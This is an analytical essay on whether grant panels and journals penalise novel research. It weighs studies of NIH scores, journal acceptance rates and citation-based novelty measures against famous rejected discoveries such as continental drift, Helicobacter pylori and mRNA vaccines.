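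At the medical school, by contrast, reviewers were harder on work close to their own. Boudreau and colleagues point out that reviewers at NIH can see the applicant's name and discuss the proposal in a meeting. Both results could be true if experts see more flaws in a proposal when they don't know who wrote it, but want their own subfield and its members to succeed. If so, hiding applicants' names might take away an advantage insiders have at NIH.

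Scientists who work on something unfamiliar are less likely to have been cited by anyone on the panel. Li's results suggest that this hurts them in two ways, because no reviewer favours them and none is well placed to recognise that their work is good. The second problem is more relevant to the charge that panels can't tell good new ideas from bad ones. A funder could reduce it by finding reviewers who know the method or the neighbouring field, but those reviewers may also be partial to the work.

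### Do scores separate good proposals from bad ones?

Love explains in *When the Experts Are Biased* how Li could study rejected applications as well as successful ones. Applicants usually publish the preliminary findings in their proposals whether or not they win the grant, so Li judged each application by the papers that came from those findings. This avoids confusing the quality of an idea with the effect of the money. But it measures work that was mostly finished when the panel met, and there is little to measure when an applicant has a new idea and no preliminary findings.

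Most research on the value of panel scores covers only funded grants. The best-known study, Danielle Li and Leila Agha's *Big names or big ideas* (2015), covered 130,000 successful NIH applications, according to Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*. Grants with better scores led to more papers and citations, even after Li and Agha allowed for the applicant's record and institution. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15 per cent fewer citations. Azoulay (2015), in *Funding Breakthrough Research at the NIH*, described the link between scores and later success as strong.

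Other researchers found almost no link between review scores and later results. Narasimhan Danthi and colleagues (2014) studied about 1,500 heart-research grants at one NIH institute and found no consistent relationship between scores and later citations. In 2016 Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed Li and Agha's data, keeping only the grants with scores in the best 20 per cent. They concluded that scores in this group were poor at separating more productive grants from less productive ones.

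Much of this conflict probably comes from the range of grants each study covered. Suppose a panel funds the best-scoring 15 per cent of proposals, and both scores and true quality follow a bell curve. The table shows the correlation that scores and quality would have among all proposals and among only the funded ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The last column gives the difference in average quality between funded and rejected proposals, in standard deviations.

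| Correlation among all proposals | Correlation among funded proposals | Quality gap between funded and rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 1.3 |

In the third row, the panel is useful for keeping out weak proposals, but a researcher who sees only the funded ones would find that scores account for about 6 per cent of the differences in quality. With only a few hundred grants and a noisy measure of success, she might find no relationship at all. A weak correlation among funded grants therefore shows that the panel is poor at choosing between high-scoring proposals, which is the choice a funder with little money has to make. The panel may still be able to tell good proposals from bad ones.

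Li and Agha's grants had a wider range of scores, because NIH sometimes funded a larger share of applications than it does now. Their result and the reanalysis by Fang and colleagues can both be right. An average difference across 130,000 grants can be quite certain and still be little help to an official choosing between two proposals with similar scores.

Researchers have a good reason to study only funded grants. If funded scientists publish more than rejected ones, the panel may have chosen well or the grant itself may have helped. When everyone studied received money, differences in their results are less likely to reflect who could afford to do the work. But studies that leave out rejected proposals can't show whether the panel missed good ones, which are the proposals that matter most to its critics.

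These studies also pool conventional and novel grants. Suppose one proposal in twenty is highly novel, and that scores are uncorrelated with quality for these proposals but have a correlation of 0.5 with quality for the rest. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the overall correlation would still be about 0.475. A panel that could not judge highly novel ideas at all could therefore appear almost as accurate as one that judged them well.

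Azoulay and Greenblatt describe the evidence on prediction as mixed, citing Li and Agha, Danthi and colleagues, and two other studies. Those two, by Stephen Cole and colleagues in 1981 and Elizabeth Pier and colleagues in 2018, examined whether separate reviewers of the same proposal agree, which is weak evidence about whether their combined verdict is accurate.

### Why the findings on novelty conflict

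The three main studies of novelty seem to contradict one another, but they measured different things at different times.

| Study | What it measured | When reviewers judged | Result for the most novel work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | Keyword pairs in the proposal that no paper had ever combined | Before the research | Lower scores |
| Veugelers and colleagues | Journal pairs that the applicant's past papers were first to cite together | Before the research | Fewer grants, among applicants with similar records |
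| Azoulay and Greenblatt | Keyword pairs in the grant's papers that first appeared within the last three years | After the first results | More renewals |

Azoulay and Greenblatt's measure includes pairs that other scientists had begun to use up to three years earlier, whereas Boudreau and colleagues counted only combinations that had never appeared before. A laboratory that quickly takes up a popular new technique would score well on Azoulay and Greenblatt's measure, and a panel would easily see the value of its work. But their result held when they counted only pairs from the past year, so the popularity of new techniques probably doesn't fully explain it.

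Timing may also matter, because a panel considering a renewal can see papers that show whether the unusual idea worked. Reviewers who doubted the idea at first may have changed their minds, as Gross and Bergstrom's model would predict. The most doubtful ideas may also have failed to win a first grant, which would leave them out of the renewal data.

The simplest account that fits all three studies is that reviewers like novelty they can recognise and mark down proposals that go much further. This would explain why scores at the medical school rose with novelty before they fell. It doesn't explain the lower renewal rates for risky grants, because those panels were reacting at least partly to results.

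The evidence that panels are biased against novelty is strongest for the most novel proposals, but even there no study has compared novel and familiar proposals known to be equally good. The claim that panels can't judge proposals at all has much less support, since scores are informative across a wide range of quality. But if scores barely separate the best proposals from one another, a funder could choose the more unusual of these and lose little expected quality. NIH plans to tell its institutes only whether an application reached the top quarter, which would let them do this, although the most novel proposals might not reach the top quarter.

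## Do journals turn away novel papers that later prove important?

Journals don't seem to reject papers for combining ideas in unusual ways, and some prefer papers that do. They are fairly good at keeping out work that will attract little notice, but much worse at recognising the few papers that later attract the most attention. The most unusual papers tend to appear in less prominent journals and take years to gain recognition.

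### Acceptance at 49 journals

Grant panels seem to give their lowest scores to the most novel proposals. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested whether journals also penalise novelty, using confidential records from two publishers. They analysed 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* between 2013 and 2018, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physical science journals in 2018. The records included rejected manuscripts, which most studies of publishing lack.

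They scored each manuscript for novelty and conventionality based on the journals it cited. For each pair of journals in its reference list, they compared how often other papers cited the two together with how often this would happen if papers cited journals at random. The novelty score came from the manuscript's most unusual pairs and the conventionality score from its typical pair, so a manuscript could score high on both.

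The journals accepted 32 per cent of the manuscripts in the sample. Among otherwise similar manuscripts, the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel, and 19.9 points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional. Manuscripts that made a few unusual connections within a familiar body of work had the best prospects. *Cell* was an exception and accepted conventional manuscripts less often.

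Most of the preference for novelty came from individual editors. They sent the most novel fifth of papers to reviewers 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel, and at *Cell* 14.5 points more often. Reviewers treated the two groups much alike, although those at the physical science journals slightly favoured novel work. When reviewers were equally enthusiastic, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 points more often, and at *Cell* 18 points more often. An editor's power to overrule lukewarm reviewers is therefore something like a golden ticket.

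Editors at *Science* use that discretion to reject about 80 per cent of manuscripts before any reviewer sees them, according to the University of Vermont's account of *Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 110,303 submissions to *Science* and *Science Advances*. The journals accepted 11.6 per cent of manuscripts from authors at the most prestigious institutions and 3.4 per cent from those at the least prestigious. Such differences were generally larger in the editors' first decisions than in peer review. The researchers couldn't tell how much editors were responding to better or more novel work and how much to the institution's prestige.

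Teplitskiy and colleagues also found that reviewers disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about conventional ones, but their measure of disagreement was coarse. It counted a request for major revisions as a favourable verdict, so a reviewer who wanted to accept a paper as it was and one who wanted major revisions would have appeared to agree.

### The rejected manuscripts that vanished

Teplitskiy and colleagues took reference lists from published papers, so they could measure a manuscript's novelty only if it was eventually published. This left out about half of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected. Partly for the same reason, they could use only 6,785 of the 44,350 submissions to the physical science journals.

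The missing manuscripts could make journals appear to prefer novelty when they don't. Suppose journals accept 20 per cent of both novel and familiar manuscripts, but 60 per cent of rejected familiar manuscripts later appear elsewhere, compared with 45 per cent of rejected novel ones. Of every 100 familiar manuscripts, a researcher would find 20 accepted and 48 rejected, an apparent acceptance rate of 29 per cent. Of every 100 novel ones, she would find 20 accepted and 36 rejected, a rate of 36 per cent. This gap is about as large as the one the real study found. If people who write novel papers are more persistent than others, the missing manuscripts would instead hide part of a real preference for novelty.

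The researchers had both the submitted and published versions of 2,778 manuscripts sent to *Cell*. Novelty at submission also predicted acceptance, so changes made during revision probably didn't produce the result. But these manuscripts had all been published too, so the check can't show what happened to those that never were.

### What a reference list can't show

A paper can be novel because it combines distant fields, without requiring anyone to give up a theory. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) gives an example from 2004, when Denk and Horstmann put a slicing machine inside an electron microscope so that they could scan the surface of a block of tissue, shave off a thin layer and scan the next. Their paper was the first to cite a particular materials science journal together with certain neuroscience journals, and the method helped researchers map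 the brain's wiring.

A paper that attacks a field's central theory may cite only the journals that everyone in the field reads. Lavoisier could have argued against phlogiston by citing only works that phlogiston chemists already read, and his paper would have scored low for novelty. The result from the 49 journals is therefore evidence about unusual combinations of knowledge, and much weaker evidence about whether reviewers trained in one framework will accept a paper from a rival one.

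Teplitskiy and colleagues chose the score partly because it agrees with experts' opinions of which papers are novel. Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019) compared the two in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, but they also cite an earlier qualitative study that cast doubt on using references to measure novelty.

A paper's topic and its references can affect its chances of acceptance differently. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, in *Topic and Knowledge-Base Interdisciplinarity in Manuscripts Submitted to Physical Science Journals*, examined 128,950 submissions to 62 journals. The acceptance rate was about 0.9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in the range of fields a manuscript cited, but about 1.2 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the range of fields its topic spanned. Both kinds of breadth were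 associated with higher acceptance at interdisciplinary journals and lower acceptance at single-discipline journals.

These effects are small, but they suggest that a score based on references captures breadth that journals favor and misses breadth that they dislike. In *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, a fuller account of the work, the researchers argue that authors also use references to show their intended readers a shared intellectual background. Some of the apparent reward for drawing on several fields may therefore be a reward for appealing to readers in this way.

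Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, compared 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications* with their reviews. Highly innovative papers received more favourable reviews when their authors promoted them more strongly. The journal had accepted all these papers, so the study can't show whether it rejected innovative papers that were promoted less strongly.

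As with grant applications, some bold work never reaches major journals, because scientists who expect a hostile reception may tone a paper down or send it to a minor journal.

### The papers that three medical journals missed

Siler, Lee and Bero (2015), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*. These journals published 62. In all, 808 were eventually published, there or elsewhere, so the researchers could compare the journals' decisions with later citations.

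On average the journals judged well. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers. Manuscripts that reviewers scored lower also received fewer citations, whether or not the journal had accepted them. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, 12 of them without review.

Missing all 14 outstanding papers is less of a failure than it sounds, because the journals published only 62 of the 808 papers. A random draw of 62 would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. If the outstanding papers had been three times as likely to get in as the average paper, the chance of missing all of them would have been only about 3 per cent. The result therefore suggests that the journals were little better than a lottery at spotting outstanding work, but it doesn't show that they were prejudiced against it. The 12 rejections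 without review are also less striking than they look, since at least one of the journals rejected about three-quarters of all its manuscripts that way.

Publication in a leading journal probably brings a paper extra citations, so the 14 rose to the top despite this disadvantage. But some of the rejections may have been sensible. Fiona Godlee, then editor of the *British Medical Journal*, pointed out that a journal for clinicians might turn down an excellent biotechnology study because it wouldn't be relevant to readers. The most-cited papers also aren't always the most novel, because scientists often cite a paper for a widely used method. Siler, Lee and Bero didn't measure novelty, so their study is evidence about importance, as measured by citations, and only indirectly about new ideas.

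Other evidence supports the view that journals judge well on average. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that manuscripts rejected by one journal gained only about 40 per cent as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. As in the golden-ticket study, an average can't show whether the rejects included a rare masterpiece.

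### Papers that change a field's direction

Fan Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tried to identify papers that redirected later work among 36,113 submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations from 2017 to 2025. A program learned from the citation network what work each paper drew on and what work it led to, and gave a paper a high score if the two were far apart. Huang used this score because a heavily cited paper may only have done well what everyone was already doing.

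Reviewers' average scores had almost no correlation with this measure (−0.003). Of the rejected papers the program could score, 10.3 per cent were in the top tenth, compared with 9.5 per cent of accepted papers. In the golden-ticket study of the same conference, however, reviewers' scores did predict citations. The two results suggest that reviewers can recognise work their colleagues will use but can't foresee which work will change the field. Huang thinks reviewers select for rigour, fit and immediate contribution, and doesn't conclude that peer review has failed.

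This result means little unless the measure is sound, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. It uses only citations between papers submitted to the conference, and it placed two winners of the conference's own best-paper award at the 26th and 8th percentiles. A noisy measure would produce a correlation near zero even if reviewers had some foresight. Still, the measure identified the conference's most-cited papers quite well, so it isn't only noise.

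Huang also reports that 71 per cent of rejected papers never reappeared on a preprint server or in another publication, which would mean that rejection by a conference often ends a paper. That figure may be too high, because the index of papers behind the study has records for at least two-thirds of the rejected submissions, although some of these may only be copies from the conference's own site. At the medical journals, four in five manuscripts were eventually published. All 14 of the rejected papers that later proved important were published elsewhere and found readers, which is the main reason to doubt that a journal's rejection alone can make an error permanent.

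### Late recognition

Wang and colleagues studied what happens to novel papers after publication. They scored 773,311 articles published in 2001 on whether they cited pairs of journals that had not been cited together before, a method the study of European Research Council applicants later used. About 89 per cent of the articles contained no new pair. The researchers called an article highly novel if it scored in the top 1 per cent of its field, and they followed its citations for 14 years.

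They reported the results as odds. The table converts the odds into approximate chances, assuming that a comparable paper with no new pairs has exactly the ordinary chance of each outcome.

| Outcome after 14 years | No new journal pairs | Highly novel |
|---|---|---|
| Among the most-cited tenth | 10% | 11.3% |
| Among the least-cited tenth | 10% | 11.3% |
| Among the most-cited 1% | 1% | 1.4% |
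| Among the most-cited 1%, counting citations from its own field | 1% | No clear difference |
| Among the most-cited 1%, counting citations from other fields | 1% | 1.6% |

Highly novel papers were thus more likely both to be highly cited and to be cited very little, but fewer than 2 in 100 were among the most-cited 1 per cent. Their advantage came from readers in other fields, which fits the worry that a field is slow to accept work that departs from its own habits. The opinions of specialists in the same subject may therefore be a poor guide to the value of a novel paper, or to whether a reviewer judged it well.

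In the first two years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most-cited 1 per cent, and they became clearly more likely only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers, which had a new pair but scored below the top 1 per cent, took at least nine years to become more likely. Denk and Horstmann's paper on their microscope reached the most-cited 1 per cent in biology eight years after it appeared.

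Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors about 18 per cent lower than those of journals that published comparable papers. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations in a given year to the papers it published in the previous two years. Novel papers attract few citations in those first years, so an editor who wants a higher impact factor has a reason to avoid them. Novel papers in high-impact journals also took longer to be recognised, so publication in lower-impact journals doesn't fully explain the delay.

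The highly novel papers did better in the long run than the journals that published them would suggest, as one would expect if leading journals had held them to a higher standard and wrongly turned some away. But the researchers saw only published papers and don't know where each was first submitted. Some authors may have gone straight to a specialist journal. Highly novel papers were also more likely to end up among the least cited, so a leading journal that accepted more of them would have published more failures as well as more successes.

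This finding and the apparently contrary preference for novelty at the 49 journals could both be right, because Teplitskiy and colleagues compared fifths of their sample, while Wang and colleagues singled out the top 1 per cent. If the acceptance rate for that top 1 per cent were 20 percentage points lower than for the rest of the most novel fifth, the average for the whole fifth would fall by only one point. Editors could therefore mildly favour novelty in general but strongly disfavour the most novel papers, much as scores at the medical school rose with a proposal's novelty before falling sharply. The two teams also defined novelty differently, one as rare combinations and the other as unprecedented ones, so the comparison is only suggestive.

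### Longer waits for a decision

Novel papers may also take longer to get through review. Liang, Mao and Li (2023), in *Bias against scientific novelty*, compared the time from submission to acceptance for 778,345 articles in 1,159 journals. They measured novelty by disruption, as Chu and Evans did in their study of large fields. The scale runs from −1 to 1. In a summary of the study, *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process?*, they estimate that the wait rises from 100 to 137 days as the score goes from −0.1 to 0.1.

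Well-known authors usually got faster decisions, but their advantage was smaller for more disruptive papers. The researchers suggest that reviewers trust a respected author on a routine claim but check a surprising one more carefully. If so, the extra weeks are partly due to reviewers doing their job properly. The wait also includes the time authors spend on revisions.

A five-week delay matters little for an idea that will take years to gain readers. The data cover only accepted papers, so they may leave out the larger delays. If two journals reject a manuscript before a third accepts it, the data include only the third journal's delay.

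### Why finished papers may do better than proposals

Grant panels seem to mark down very novel proposals, while journals often accept novel papers more readily. Teplitskiy and colleagues think Gross and Bergstrom's model explains the difference, because the author of a finished paper has results to persuade sceptics with and a grant applicant does not. The NIH grant renewals studied by Azoulay and Greenblatt only partly fit this explanation. Panels could see each grant's first papers, and they renewed grants with more novel papers more often, but they still renewed risky grants less often than safe ones.

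The difference could also arise if every reviewer applied the same standard. Suppose scientists start 100 novel projects and 100 familiar ones, and 30 of the novel projects work compared with 60 of the familiar ones. Scientists write up only the projects that work, and journals accept 40 per cent of the novel manuscripts and 32 per cent of the familiar ones. Journals accept novel manuscripts more often, but only 12 of the novel projects end in a publication, against 19 of the familiar ones. A grant panel that marked the novel projects down would be reacting to failures that never reached the journals. The scientists Foster and colleagues studied seemed to face a greater risk of not publishing when they tried something new, and this could be because more of their novel projects failed before submission, even if every editor favoured novel work.

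Grant panels also make their decisions before journals do. If panels have already refused to fund the boldest projects, the novel manuscripts that reach a journal come from projects that seemed safe enough to fund or were cheap enough to do without a grant.

To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to follow the same ideas through both grant review and journal review. The recent studies by Huang, Xiang's team and Zhang's team each examine only one of the two. A researcher could start with Li's method of tracing the papers that grew out of rejected grant applications. A funder could measure the novelty of each proposal, find the resulting manuscripts and ask publishers how editors and reviewers received them. If journals welcomed ideas that a grant panel had disliked, that would support Gross and Bergstrom's explanation, provided the researcher also counted the rejected ideas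 that never produced a manuscript.

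## Do the famous rejected discoveries show that the filter fails?

The famous cases show that experts sometimes reject correct ideas, but not how often they do so or whether the filter does better than chance. The cases are still useful because they show what the experts knew when they rejected an idea and how it got past them. In several of the best-known cases, a formal rejection delayed the idea by only a few months, while the evidence that eventually convinced people took years to collect.

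### Continental drift

In 1912 Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. He had good evidence for the single landmass. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the same fossils and rock formations occur on both sides of the Atlantic. But he couldn't explain what moved the continents. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak. Wegener also believed that Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres a year, but the real speed is about two centimetres a year.

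Journals did not keep Wegener's theory of continental drift out of print. His book went through four German editions between 1915 and 1929 and appeared in English in 1924. But he failed to win the support of leading geologists, especially in the United States, where several attacked the theory at a 1926 symposium in New York. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested a better mechanism, slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust, but this changed few minds. The historian Naomi Oreskes argues in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999) that American geologists rejected the theory largely because it conflicted with their methods and standards, not simply because it lacked a mechanism.

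Geologists accepted continental drift in the 1960s, after surveys largely paid for by the US Navy revealed magnetic stripes in the rock of the sea floor. In 1963 the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley explained that the stripes appear because new crust forms at mid-ocean ridges, spreads outwards and records each reversal of the Earth's magnetic field. *Nature* and the *Journal of Geophysical Research* both rejected his paper. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews published the same explanation in *Nature* that September, so Morley lost much of the credit, but the rejections hardly delayed geology.

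By about 1970, most geologists accepted that continents move, more than half a century after Wegener proposed it. Journals and grant panels caused very little of that delay. Geologists in 1926 correctly rejected Wegener's mechanism but mistakenly let its failure outweigh the evidence that the continents had moved.

### The bacterial cause of ulcers

For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach acid for ulcers and treated patients by reducing it. In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in samples of stomach lining. Warren recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter* (2005), that well-preserved samples were rare before 1970. By the late 1970s doctors could easily take them from living patients with a flexible endoscope.

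In 1982 Warren and Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, examined samples from 100 patients. They found the bacteria, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, in every patient with an ulcer of the duodenum (the first part of the intestine) and in 80 per cent of those with a stomach ulcer (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005, *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*).

The Gastroenterological Society of Australia rejected this work for its 1983 meeting. It accepted 56 of 67 submissions, according to the rejection letter quoted in *Adventures with spiral bugs and Helicobacter* (Lee, 2021), so the organisers had placed a discovery that later won a Nobel Prize among the bottom sixth. Marshall had also submitted the work to a conference in Brussels on *Campylobacter*, a similar kind of bacterium, and researchers there were intrigued. Lee, a microbiologist who was in the audience, thinks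 they were more open because they had not grown up believing that the stomach was sterile.

*The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published two short letters about the bacteria in June 1983. When the full paper arrived in January 1984, the editor, Ian Munro, couldn't find reviewers who agreed that it was important. He thought the journal should publish it anyway, and it appeared that June.

Gatekeeping had delayed the idea that bacteria cause ulcers by months. Gastroenterologists took about ten more years to accept it, partly because the evidence was still weak. *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (Thagard, 1997) describes the mid-1980s evidence that the bacteria caused ulcers as "meager". The 1982 study showed only that the bacteria and ulcers occurred together. In 1984 Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but not an ulcer.

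Better evidence came from a trial that Marshall and his colleagues published in 1988. Ulcers healed in 92 per cent of patients whose bacteria had gone and 61 per cent of those whose bacteria remained. Other teams then ran their own trials. In 1994 a panel of experts, chosen by NIH because they had no stake in the dispute, concluded in *Helicobacter pylori in peptic ulcer disease* that infected ulcer patients needed antimicrobial drugs as well as drugs to reduce acid.

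Researchers had not ignored the idea in the meantime. *Predictive Effects of Novelty Measured by Temporal Embeddings* (2018) reports that about a tenth of the research articles on ulcers published in 1986 cited Marshall and Warren's 1984 paper. In Thagard's account, microbiologists took the idea seriously first, and this made gastroenterologists look again. Marshall and Warren also did their early work with their hospitals' own resources, so no grant panel had to approve it.

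### A correction to the ulcer story

The neglect before 1979 is more troubling, because scientists had seen bacteria in stomachs since the nineteenth century. In the usual account, described by Šešelja and Straßer in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, researchers investigated acid and bacteria side by side until 1954. That year Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in samples from 1,180 people. He had used a stain unsuitable for detecting them, and his result supposedly ended the search. Philosophers who use the bandit model made this their main example of lock-in.

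Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested this account on 162 English-language papers about the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed them in detail, while 145 mentioned acid. Researchers had largely given up on bacteria before Palmer published. The search covered one database and could have missed papers that referred only to "infection" or "streptococci", but probably not enough of them to close the gap.

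Researchers had some good reasons for giving up on a bacterial cause of ulcers. Earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong organisms, and others could not reproduce their results. One of these bacteriologists, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection started around the mouth and advised surgeons to remove its source. Treatments based on the acid theory also helped patients, and cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion remained the most reliable one until the late 1970s.

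They also overlooked a promising lead from 1940, when Freedberg and Barron found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients. Palmer later cited their paper but used the kind of stain they had warned against. Even Lee, who spent his career on such bacteria, missed one. He discovered that a photograph in his own 1968 *Nature* paper almost certainly showed a *Helicobacter* from a mouse.

Nobody has yet shown that gatekeeping contributed to the neglect of the bacterial theory. Radomski and colleagues suggest examining old funding applications to find out whether anyone applied for money to study the theory and whether they got it. If nobody applied, rejections by grant panels can't explain the neglect.

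### Two ideas that grant panels refused

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked NIH for money to test whether he could alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells by adding a piece of DNA that would replace the matching stretch in the cell. The panel refused because it thought the new DNA had only a "vanishingly small probability" of finding its match. By Capecchi's account, quoted in Campanario (2009), *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, he had good evidence by 1984 that the method worked. He applied again to the same panel, whose reply began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize in 2007 for the research, which lets scientists breed mice with chosen genes switched off.

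The panel first judged the idea as Gross and Bergstrom's model predicts honest reviewers will when they think a claim is almost certainly false. It also changed its mind as soon as it saw results. But Capecchi could produce those results only because he had spent money from his other projects on the idea the panel disliked.

Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian-born biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, had less money to fall back on. In the 1990s she repeatedly applied for grants to develop medicines from messenger RNA, which carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. Other researchers had shown in 1990 that mice injected with it made the protein it coded for. But the molecule broke down quickly and caused inflammation, and funders turned her down. In 1995 the university demoted her, ending her hopes of a permanent professorship there.

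She stayed on, and in the late 1990s began working with Drew Weissman, an immunologist who wanted to make vaccines. In 2005 they showed that swapping one of RNA's building blocks for a slightly different one prevented most of the inflammation. By Karikó's account, *Nature* rejected the paper as an incremental contribution. The journal *Immunity* published it the same year. BioNTech and Moderna later used the method in their COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators authorised in December 2020, and Karikó and Weissman won a Nobel Prize in 2023.

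The reviewers of the 1990s were right that messenger RNA didn't yet work as a medicine. That objection became much weaker after the 2005 paper offered a solution to one of the main problems. The university's decision to demote Karikó was the most dangerous refusal in these cases, because it could have driven out one of the few people working on the idea. The idea might still have survived without her, because others were pursuing it too, including the German company CureVac, founded in 2000.

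### How common are such rejections?

The sociologist Bernard Barber drew attention to the general pattern in *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery*, a 1961 article in *Science*. He thought scholars had studied religious and ideological resistance to science much more closely than resistance by scientists themselves. One of his examples is a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh, father of the Lord Rayleigh whose hydrogen result Polanyi's colleagues ignored. A committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank when Rayleigh's name was missing from it, then found merit in it after learning that he had written it.

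Campanario searched the memoirs, lectures and interviews of Nobel-winning scientists. He found 24 whose prizewinning work had met resistance from editors or referees, and 19 whose discoveries had met scepticism from other scientists. More than 500 people had won science Nobels by then, so the 24 were fewer than one in twenty laureates. The true number is probably higher, because many laureates never wrote about their rejections.

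Few of the rejections in his collection came from a referee who thought the idea impossible. One such referee rejected the paper on superfluid helium-3, a liquid that flows without friction, and the discoverers had to persuade the editor to publish it.

- **Subject matter.** A biochemical journal thought that Arne Tiselius's method of separating proteins was too "physical".
- **Lack of space.** In 1937 *Nature* told Hans Krebs that it had enough letters for seven or eight weeks. It offered to hold his account of the citric acid cycle, a central part of how cells get energy from food.
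- **Terminology.** All three referees of a *Nature* paper by Thomas Cech and a colleague objected to describing RNA in terms usually reserved for enzymes, which biologists believed were always proteins.
- **Errors.** *Physical Review Letters* turned down Robert Laughlin's first theory of an effect in quantum physics because a referee had found mistakes in it.

Laughlin's referee was right, but Cech's referees most resemble the reviewers Kuhn worried about, who judge a new finding by the concepts it challenges.

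The delays in these stories are also often shorter than they sound. Inquirer's *Not so fast* (2019) notes that *Nature* rejected a paper by Peter Ratcliffe in 1992, 27 years before he shared a Nobel Prize. But that gap is the time until the prize, not the delay the journal caused. Another journal published Krebs's rejected paper within two months, 16 years before he won his prize.

Publication doesn't guarantee attention either. Allan Cormack published work that led to the CT scanner in a well-known physics journal in 1963 and 1964, but it received only seven citations before 1973.

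### The ideas missing from the lists

Campanario warns that he did not collect his cases systematically, so they can't represent all laureates. A more serious problem is that any list of vindicated discoveries leaves out the wrong ideas that referees were right to refuse and the correct ideas that never recovered. Slavov Lab's *Papers that triumphed over their rejections* (2014), for instance, includes only papers that proved exceptionally influential and whose rejections are well documented.

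*H. pylori, plausibility and Greek tragedy*, by the physician Kimball Atwood in Science-Based Medicine, describes John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner who was nearly forgotten in this way. Lykoudis began treating ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics in 1958 and eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966. He asked the Greek government to compare his pills with the usual treatment in 100 patients, and officials refused. A medical association fined him, and he died in 1980, just before Marshall and Warren began working together.

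Atwood thinks Lykoudis was probably treated unfairly, but points out that he had much in common with people who are wrong. Lykoudis never identified the bacterium, his notes did not record how each patient fared, and he relied on grateful testimonials. Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with enzymes and coffee enemas, also relied on testimonials and also asked for a proper trial. When the trial was run, patients with pancreatic cancer who chose his regimen lived for a median of 4.3 months, compared with 14 months for those who chose chemotherapy. An editor who had read only the two men's testimonials could not have known which of them was right, but only Lykoudis now appears in histories of misunderstood pioneers.

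Lists of successes also make it look normal for rejected ideas to recover. Marshall found microbiologists who would listen, Capecchi had other grants, and Krebs had another journal. An idea without such an alternative would be missing from the list, so these cases can't show that lock-in is rare. We know that Lykoudis was probably right only because other people later made the same discovery independently.

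Defenders of peer review choose their examples in the same way. N-rays and Lord Rayleigh's hydrogen result show that experts are sometimes right to be sceptical, but a list of such cases leaves out the good ideas that the same scepticism stopped.

Past cases can't settle a present dispute either. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder* argues that *Helicobacter pylori* doesn't cause ulcers and that the current consensus is the real mistake. The trials in which ulcers healed after doctors removed the bacteria are strong evidence against this. Gastroenterologists once rejected Marshall, but that isn't evidence for or against their current view.

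### Why nearly every rejection can be correct

Suppose scientists propose 1,000 unconventional ideas, of which 10 are right. An informative filter passes half of the right ideas and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, while an uninformative filter passes 5 per cent of each.

| | Informative filter | Uninformative filter |
|---|---|---|
| Right ideas that pass | 5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong ideas that pass | 49.5 | 49.5 |
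| Right ideas rejected | 5 | 9.5 |
| Wrong ideas rejected | 940.5 | 940.5 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Share of passing ideas that are right | 9.2% | 1.0% |

When most ideas are wrong, a high share of correct rejections is little evidence of good judgment. More than 99 per cent of the informative filter's rejections are correct, but the uninformative filter or a funder that drew lots would do almost as well, because 99 per cent of the ideas were wrong to begin with.

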